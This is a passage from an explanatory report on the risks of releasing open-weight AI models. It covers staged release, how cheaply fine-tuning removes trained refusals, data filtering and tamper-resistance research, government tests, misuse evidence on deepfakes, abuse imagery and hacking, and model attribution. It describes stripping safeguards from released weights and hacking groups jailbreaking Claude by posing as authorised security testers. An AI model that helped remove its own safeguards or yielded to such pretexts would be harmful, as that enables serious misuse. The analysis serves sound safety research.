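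A developer could combine these approaches by first testing a model, then offering it to vetted defenders, then opening a hosted service, and finally publishing the weights. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to release once society is better prepared and safeguards have improved. The developer would need to decide in advance what evidence would justify publication; otherwise, a temporary delay could easily become permanent.

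## Do safeguards last once the weights are public?

A staged release ends with weights anyone can download, so it works only if enough protection remains after that. Account checks, filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers and don't come with the weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the model, and a careful host may use them, but anyone running their own copy can leave them out.

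The only safeguards that come with downloaded weights are those created by training. A model may have learned to refuse certain requests, or it may lack the knowledge to answer them.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The service | Gone, unless a host runs its own |
| Filters on requests and answers | The service | Optional for whoever runs the model |
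| Monitoring and logs | The service | Gone, unless a host keeps them |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Stay until someone trains them away |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Stays missing until someone supplies it |

### Why refusals are cheap to remove

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. A much shorter stage afterwards teaches it when to refuse, but the knowledge behind the refused answer mostly stays in the weights. In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues compared the effect of this kind of later training to a wrapper around the model's existing abilities.

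Removing the refusals therefore takes little data and computing power, because it only requires changing how the model responds, not teaching it any biology. Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single pattern of internal activity controls refusals fits this explanation.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models with one of the strongest defences that developers can add after the main training and trained them further on harmless text unrelated to biology. The defence quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could weaken the model's safeguards in the same way, and might not notice unless it tests the model again.

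### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers used the training methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

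They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

In biology the model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it always declined to answer. The altered version scored higher than experts on those questions, but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four tests, it scored one point higher than o3, one of the company's closed models, on one test and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's open R1 model.

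The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The training had no refusals to remove, because gpt-oss had never declined these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

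OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if the model can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking.

OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe enough to publish because even a well-funded attacker couldn't make it very dangerous, not because of its refusals. That argument fails once models are strong enough, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability. The result is therefore weak evidence about much stronger models released since, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

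The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because OpenAI didn't give the other open models the same harmful training. But it may have understated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because a real attacker might have better data or tools. The hacking exercises, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although outsiders can repeat the experiment because the weights are public.

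### Leaving the knowledge out

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material out of the training text and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. The cut had no visible effect. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. This may be because half of a large dataset is enough to learn from.

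O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, went much further by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but for some of them the team first removed text related to biological threats from the training data. A filter searched each document for listed terms and flagged any document with at least two of them. A small classifier then judged what each flagged document was about. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

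To measure the effect, the team used multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless topics close to bioweapons research. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. It also added a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

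The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

In absolute terms, this is still a small obstacle. One attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The research collection used in their attack cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its tests, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Nobody yet knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

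The team also tried adding false information about biological threats in the last part of training, expecting this to strengthen the protection. It didn't, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The team suspects that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### When someone supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still answer questions about text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well with the abstracts, because finding an answer in a passage takes general reading ability, which the filter had not removed. An attacker could supply the passage or connect the model to a search tool that finds it.

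This matters less than it first seems, because a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. The model would help most where the material is easy to find but hard to understand or combine.

The team partly solved the problem with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the questions even when given the abstract. But when the researchers trained a model further and also gave it the abstract, every defence they tested failed.

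Filtering training data also seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic or harmful text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be abusive from many kinds of text, while precise scientific facts appear in only a few documents.

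If this is right, filtering may work less well for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming and persistence as well as specific knowledge of software flaws. No developer wants to remove those general skills. The failures OpenAI saw in gpt-oss were mostly general, so a model that gets better at long tasks may also get better at hacking without any new hacking data. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro might therefore be easier to undo than the removal of virology data. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were small, handled only text and had no chat training.

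### Training a model to resist

Filtering has to happen before the main training, so it can't help a developer whose model already has the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model so that such attacks would achieve less. They described their method as the first to prove robust under the rigorous tests they considered.

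That December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published a study of how researchers evaluate such safeguards. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that study and a later one by Zora Che and colleagues both found that the Tamirisa team's method did not withstand fine-tuning well. The method also made the model less fluent and worse at tasks unrelated to the safeguard.

A safeguard trained against simulated attacks may resist only similar attacks. Real attackers can study the published weights, try many settings and keep whichever works. Because one successful attack is enough to defeat a safeguard, its designers can show that it is durable only by ruling out every attack that attackers have the resources to run.

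By early 2026 researchers still had no agreed way to compare defences. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" to researchers choosing their own attacks, assumptions and measures for each paper. It introduces a shared set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. Shared tests make it harder to publish a defence that works only against its designers' own attacks, though they don't themselves protect any model.

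### What government testers found

Released models often have weaker safeguards than these research defences. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese open-weight models.

NIST's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in both security and performance. The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Because the government was using the results to promote American AI, how it chose its comparisons deserves a close look.

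CAISI's later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was more mixed. The model helped develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks, requests worded to get past refusals, better than other Chinese open-weight models the agency had tested. That resistance is useful to a company that puts GLM-5.2 in a public chatbot, but CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

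*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covered the model's safeguards and found that they didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking, so an attacker would have had little to remove. K3 was limited mainly by its hacking ability. In 41 exercises based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models averaged 20 out of 41. It completed the 32-step simulated break-in to a company network once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

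These scores understate K3's importance to an attacker in one respect. The institutes switched off the American models' service safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Anyone with enough hardware can use all of K3's abilities, while an attacker who wants a closed model's stronger abilities has to get past its safeguards and then avoid being noticed.

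### Meta's release thresholds

Meta has described in more detail than most developers how it decides whether a model is safe to publish. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it used for the closed Muse Spark, Meta rates a model's risk before safeguards as "moderate or lower", "high", or "critical". It will release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. When considering whether to release a model's weights, Meta trains the model further in dangerous fields to estimate how capable someone could make it. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model, whereas for a closed service it considers only attackers who send requests.

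For most hacking risks, Meta starts by testing the model on simple challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten tries at each challenge, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower and can stop testing. Otherwise, Meta must run harder tests before release. A model can get a high rating by completing a single realistic attack on a company-sized network without setting off any alarms. K3's one success in the British and American tests wouldn't meet this standard by itself, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the testers didn't penalise actions that would have triggered alerts.

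In Meta's example of an acceptable standard for biology, a model whose risk is above moderate should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests under those attacks, although Meta may set a higher standard for more capable models. Meta reports that the closed Muse Spark scored 98.0 on the basic test, compared with 74.7 for GPT-5.4.

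Meta says its standards apply equally to open and closed releases, but a refusal score means much less for an open one. In an experiment, OpenAI got a model to answer a set of questions it had always refused. A score of 98 measures how the model behaves when it is released, not how much work it would take to change that behavior.

Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met its release thresholds and claimed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It left the detailed results to the model card and promised a fuller report.

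Meta doesn't say in the announcement why the model passed. If Meta trained it to assist with harm and found that it still couldn't help much, the finding should hold up reasonably well after release. If it passed mainly because it refused dangerous requests, there is much less reason to expect that. The thresholds may also have changed, since the announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the earlier document.

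### What differs when closed safeguards fail

People also get around the safeguards on closed models, by disguising a request or splitting a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as its biology benchmark, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model this way. Wallace and colleagues were therefore comparing an open model at its worst with a closed model whose safeguards had failed completely.

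A bypass on a closed service may not last, because the developer can notice it and change the filters, after which the attacker has to start again.

Once a model's weights are public, one person can remove its refusals and upload the modified version for others, who don't need to know how the refusals were removed. Such versions were already easy to find when OpenAI ran its study. An open model's safeguards therefore have to deter the most skilled person willing to share the result, whereas a closed service has to handle each user separately.

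A closed model is most like an open one when its developer lets customers fine-tune it. Meta's framework treats this much like an open release, because these customers can also retrain the model. But the developer still holds the altered copy, so it can inspect the training data, test the result and shut the model down.

### A test of durability

To show that a safeguard is durable enough for release, a developer would need to give the weights to testers it doesn't control and let them try to defeat it. The testers should decide on their budget and the passing score before they start, and the test should meet these conditions:

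- The budget matches that of the strongest attacker the developer is worried about. OpenAI's budget in the millions of dollars is a reasonable starting point for a leading model.
- The testers can retrain the model, alter its internal activity, supply documents and tools, and combine these methods. The defences in *Deep Ignorance* would have failed this part.
- They measure how much the altered model can help with harm, since the number of refusals may say little about that.
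- They give the best existing open models the same treatment, which OpenAI did not do.
- They also fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes, to see whether honest users would break the safeguard by accident.

The passing score should depend on what an attacker could do without the new model. Suppose defeating the safeguard costs $1 million. If retraining an older open model for $100,000 would help an attacker just as much, the safeguard is strong enough, because nobody would have a reason to attack it. If no other model offers the same help, $1 million may not deter a government or a rich criminal group. In that case, the developer should keep the weights private unless testers with a much larger budget also fail to defeat the safeguard.

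The developer would also need a safety margin, because attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper after the weights are public. Testers could repeat the attacks on the published model every few months. If the safeguard later fails, the developer can at least avoid relying on it for the next model.

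## How much misuse do open models add?

Someone who writes a scam email with an open model might otherwise have used ChatGPT or written it by hand. A case of misuse therefore doesn't show by itself that releasing the model did harm. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models, older open models and other tools already allow.

### Six questions

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, split the problem into six parts, which an analyst works through for one kind of misuse at a time:

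1. Threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources?
2. Existing risk: how much of this harm happens without open models?
3. Existing defences: what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws?
4. Added risk: what evidence is there that open models make it worse?
5. Ease of defence: could new or better defences deal with the increase?
6. Assumptions: what has to stay true for the answer to hold?

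The team checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found gaps in six. These studies couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though they weren't necessarily wrong. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available.

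Some of the 25 co-authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all had a stake in open models, though the co-authors wrote in their own names. The method leaves out the benefits of a release and dangers nobody has thought of yet. But it can still show that open models add risk, as it does for sexual images made without the subject's consent.

### The method applied to sexual images

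The people who make these images are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram. They target people they know as well as public figures.

People had tools for making fake sexualised images before open models existed. They have long used Photoshop, and face-swapping software became popular in the 2010s. Users of one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

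Existing defences mainly target the distribution of images. Social media companies can take them down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. The older software runs on ordinary computers and is too widespread to withdraw.

People can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, others can use it without the skill that Photoshop requires. A closed image service can block requests for such images, but people running an open model can easily get around its safeguards.

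New defences look difficult because many image models run on a laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more practical to target models tailored to this purpose and the images themselves. Laws such as the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect in December 2026, can help, but people can still share images through anonymous or encrypted channels.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk here. They assume that people will keep misusing models that are already public, even if later ones have strong safeguards.

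The weakest part of this case is the comparison with closed services, because closed services don't always block such requests. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, xAI's closed service, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. But xAI could restrict the image feature afterwards because it ran the service.

### Deepfakes and child abuse material

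Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the best count of deepfake tools in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They searched Civitai, a hub for image models, for derivative models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. The tag almost always meant that the model was for producing realistic pictures of a real person. One user had uploaded 975 of them. Some of the targets were not well known, including a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

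The researchers also hand-labelled the variants of two popular open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

These figures measure the supply of tools, not the number of sexual images. A downloaded model might produce thousands of images or none. Makers tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", though Civitai's rules gave them a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The study also covers only public models up to December 2024.

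The main source on child sexual abuse material is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery online and works to remove it. In *Harm without limits* (2026), it counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic abuse in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos a year earlier. In the first half of 2026 the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These newer figures cover only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes, so they aren't comparable with the 8,029.

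AI-generated material still appears in a small share of confirmed reports of child abuse imagery. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of these, 491 contained realistic AI-generated material, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), although one report can contain many images.

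Children are also reporting more fake images of themselves. British children sent 420 such reports to a removal service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software.

The totals cover every kind of AI tool, so they don't show how much of the material came from open models. The evidence on that comes from offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems their "tool of choice", and its analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud services because the companies that run them could trace users. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use a cloud service. One forum offered 202 customised models in December 2025, some of them for depicting identified victims.

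This is unusually direct evidence of marginal risk. These offenders could use closed services but consider them too dangerous, so without open models many would have to take that risk, use older tools, or give up.

### Hacking

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searching for software flaws, which is one part of hacking. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded at it with an open model, and they noted that attackers already had other tools and that defenders could search their own systems first. They said they were assuming that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

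Attackers have since used open models repeatedly. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to Alibaba's open Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments say is part of Russian military intelligence.

Most of the cases from 2026 involve DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, July 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used its models against Asian organisations. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes spies who combined DeepSeek with another commercial model. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they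 began using AI to do routine work and develop malware. AI may not have caused all of that increase, and a closed model might have had the same effect.

CrowdStrike, a security company, has published better evidence on which models attackers prefer. It studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026 and had left their servers open to anyone on the internet. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests. One group broke into at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care.

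The groups mostly chose Claude even though they could have relied entirely on DeepSeek's free weights, which suggests that open models weren't essential to these attacks. They also exploited familiar weaknesses that the victims could have fixed, and almost always used older models. But open models might still matter by making attacks cheaper. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main barrier to expanding such campaigns is the cost of running the models, not engineering complexity.

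By December the comparison looked less reassuring. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking its new simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a small network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. Moonshot had cut hacking data from Kimi before releasing it, yet the model refused none of AISI's tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no active defenders, and neither model broke into the hardest one, though two newer OpenAI models had.

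Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos and watches for dangerous requests, while anyone with the hardware can run Kimi unobserved. The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends partly on how well companies control their closed models. A similar open model adds little risk when attackers can easily trick Claude, but adds more as companies get better at stopping them.

### Influence campaigns and scams

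OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Propagandists have since used both open and closed models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that its models hadn't helped any of them reach a much larger audience. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI services.

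Running its own model protects CopyCop from being banned by an AI company. But it still has to find and convince readers, and a private copy of Llama is no better for that than a closed model of similar ability. The added risk therefore seems small so far, although it could grow if open models become much more persuasive.

Scammers also don't seem to care much whether a model is open or closed. In 2023 criminals could subscribe to WormGPT, a service whose seller said it was based on EleutherAI's open GPT-J. Two years later, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services sold under the same name. One ran on Mistral's open Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed Grok.

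In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues used closed models to research people and write them personalised phishing emails. Recipients clicked on a link in 54% of cases, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for ordinary spam was 12%. Since closed models can already do this well, an open one mainly offers attackers privacy and a lower price. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

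### Biological harm

The evidence on biological misuse comes from tests rather than actual attacks. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, by RAND and OpenAI, in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

Newer models help novices much more with written questions. In early 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues reported that novices who could use language models answered questions relevant to biological risk about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet.

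In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet for laboratory tasks requiring some of the skills needed to produce a virus. About 5% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the data were consistent with anything from a modest decrease in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling.

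These results make sense together if novices mainly lack practical skill, which they can't get just by asking questions. The results are somewhat reassuring about models from mid-2025, but less so about the stronger ones released since.

Open models are probably now more capable overall than the models in that trial, since the best ones trail the frontier by only months. OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss had already roughly matched the closed o3 model on several biology tests. So a novice running an open model privately could probably get at least as much help today as the trial's participants did, without any company noticing. The benefit measured in the trial was small, but a single successful attack could kill a great many people, so even a small increase in the probability of one matters more than it would for scams.

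### Why incident counts mislead

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of people misusing their services. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) covers one from September 2026. Moonshot can't publish the same kind of report about downloaded copies of Kimi, because it never sees what people ask them.

Invented numbers show how much this can distort a comparison:

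| | Closed models | Private copies of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful campaigns | 100 | 300 |
| Share that anyone discovers | 30% | 2% |
| Known cases | 30 | 6 |

Five of the six known cases involved closed models and one involved an open model, but criminals could still have used open models three times as often as closed ones if investigators missed most of the open-model campaigns. The six cases could also come from a total of just twelve campaigns, if investigators discovered half of them. The count of known cases can't distinguish between these possibilities.

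The problem is smaller for the largest open models, which most people must rent from a host that can see their requests. It is worst for image models and small language models that run on a home computer.

Evidence from outside the AI companies avoids some of this bias. CrowdStrike learned about its four groups from the groups' own servers, so it could see both kinds of model. But attackers who leave a server unsecured may also be careless about using a service that can identify them, while those who run a private copy to avoid notice will probably secure their servers too. The Internet Watch Foundation says that much of the abuse material is on offline devices and encrypted networks that it can't see.

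Some harm that open models make possible may also be mistaken for misuse of closed models alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

### When every release looks harmless

Suppose each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 8% more damaging than the last one did. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, but after ten releases the attack is more than twice as damaging (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16).

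A developer that compares its model only with the latest open one can get a misleading picture of how much misuse open models add. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem in their second question, which is how much harm there would be without any open models. DeepSeek's release tiers are partly vulnerable to it, because a stronger open model from a competitor can move a DeepSeek model into the most lenient tier.

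Comparing open models with the newest closed ones can hide how dangerous open models are becoming, because closed models keep improving too. According to Martin, AISI finds that the best open models consistently trail by about four to seven months. If that gap holds, open models will always look unremarkable by comparison, however dangerous both become.

Image models offer some evidence that even small improvements in open models can increase misuse. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads to Civitai of models for generating images of celebrities jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. People had already been making deepfakes with Stable Diffusion for two years, so a simple comparison of what the two models made possible might have missed this increase. Of the Flux variants the researchers examined, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% for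 Stable Diffusion. Flux was better and easier to customise, which plausibly explains the increase, though other things may have changed at the same time.

A fixed starting point ignores improvements in defences, so testing a 2026 model against the networks of 2023 would exaggerate the danger. It would be better to track the total harm since a fixed date, allow for today's defences, and assess models of similar ability together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends setting explicit triggers for new evaluations, since a comparison made on release day can't account for what people do to the model later.

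### Data that would settle the question

Better data could replace much of this guesswork:

- Police and security companies could record which models they find on seized devices and attackers' servers, and whether the offender ran them privately. They would need to do this for a random sample of cases, including those with no sign of AI.
- Large hosts of open models could publish misuse reports in the same format as OpenAI and Anthropic, with the total amount of use, so that others could compare rates.
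- Researchers could randomly assign novices to use only the internet, an older open model, a new open model without its refusals, or a closed model with its safeguards on. The difference between the new open model and the best of the others would measure its marginal risk directly.
- The Internet Watch Foundation and similar groups could repeat the same searches every month, with the same effort, and compare the results with the release dates of new models.

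The trials would be most useful for biology, where waiting for real cases would be reckless. For hacking and abuse imagery, the quickest way to start would be with police and security companies, which already have the devices and server records.

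## Can a harmful model be traced to those who made it?

Police who find an AI model on a seized computer may want to know which base model it came from, who modified it, and who used it to do harm. People call all of this "attribution", but each question needs different evidence.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model did it come from? | The weights, or the model's answers to test questions | Anyone with a copy, or with access to a service that runs it |
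| Who modified it? | Upload records, account details, training files | The hub, the host or the modifier |
| Who used it? | Logs of requests, or files on the user's device | The host, or only the user if the model runs privately |

The base model is usually the easiest to identify, because fine-tuning leaves many traces of the original. But finding that a model was built on Qwen doesn't reveal who modified it, since anyone can download Qwen. Even the account that uploaded the modified version may belong to someone who merely copied it.

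The user is hardest to find when the model runs privately. Outsiders may see only the harmful text or image, and thousands of people with identical copies could have made it. Investigators then have to rely on seized devices, witnesses and the user's mistakes.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can add a tag that names its parent and identifies the new model as a fine-tune, a merge of several models, a quantised version (compressed by storing each weight less precisely), or an adapter (a small file of changes that works together with the parent). The researchers linked these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives across five generations, and some families ran to nearly 40 generations.

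Qwen's family is far larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of the year. The count covers only Hugging Face, but TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba also runs its own distribution platform, ModelScope.

The trees depend on tags that name each model's parent, but the tags are optional and nobody checks them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent. Some of the others are original models that have no parent, but anyone who modifies a model for a harmful purpose has a reason to leave the tag blank.

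### How licences and documentation fade

Even when a derivative names its parent, it may not keep the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 parent-child pairs and found that the licences differed in 15%. Most of the changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. For instance, Google's older Gemma terms banned certain uses and required anyone passing on a modified version to include the agreement. When a derivative of a Gemma model changed licence, it most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, though some uploaders may simply have picked a familiar label.

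Derivative models also come with less documentation. Their model cards, which describe a model's uses and risks, are on average about half as long as those of their parent models, and about 30% contain wording that suggests software wrote them. An investigator looking at a model several generations down will therefore often find little about how its maker trained it.

Licence terms are most likely to disappear when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. Special machine-learning licences, which may ban uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Among applications built on the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 of the 321 with a declared licence had dropped the model's terms. An earlier and broader audit, *From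 Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of all model-to-application steps replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms.

These figures describe labels and don't prove that anyone breached a licence. An application's licence may cover only its own code. The model's terms can then still apply, but the next developer gets no warning of them. The 2026 study also covers only popular models that declare their training data, and just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare theirs.

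*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that models whose licences include acceptable-use policies account for a growing share of downloads. These policies will do little to restrain the people who use the finished applications if the terms are rarely passed on to them.

### Comparing weights

When the tags are missing or false, researchers can compare the models themselves. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, and their order depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in the same order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. If the matched units tend to be in the same positions, the two models almost certainly share an ancestor.

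The team tried this method on 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. It worked even on a model whose further training used 37.5% as much text as Llama 2's original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2.

Shuffling the units defeats this test without changing how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that lines up the units before comparing them. It withstands shuffling, and even the retraining of individual layers, but can't give an exact probability that a match is due to chance. A match under either test doesn't show which model came first, because two fine-tunes of the same parent match each other.

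Such comparisons are becoming easier to run. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical small model instead of all 15 gigabytes. In their test, it found the right parent for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated ones. With a sample that small, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. However, the tool found no parent for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) finds that existing weight fingerprints, the patterns used to recognise a model, fail in many cases.

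In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu model and those of a Qwen model. Huawei denied that Pangu derived from Qwen. Outsiders could make little of the score until they learned that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Even then, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the analysis, which had been taken offline.

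Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because a distilled model inherits none of the other model's weights. Such a comparison therefore couldn't settle the accusation that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Claude, even if Anthropic let someone examine Claude's weights.

### Comparing answers

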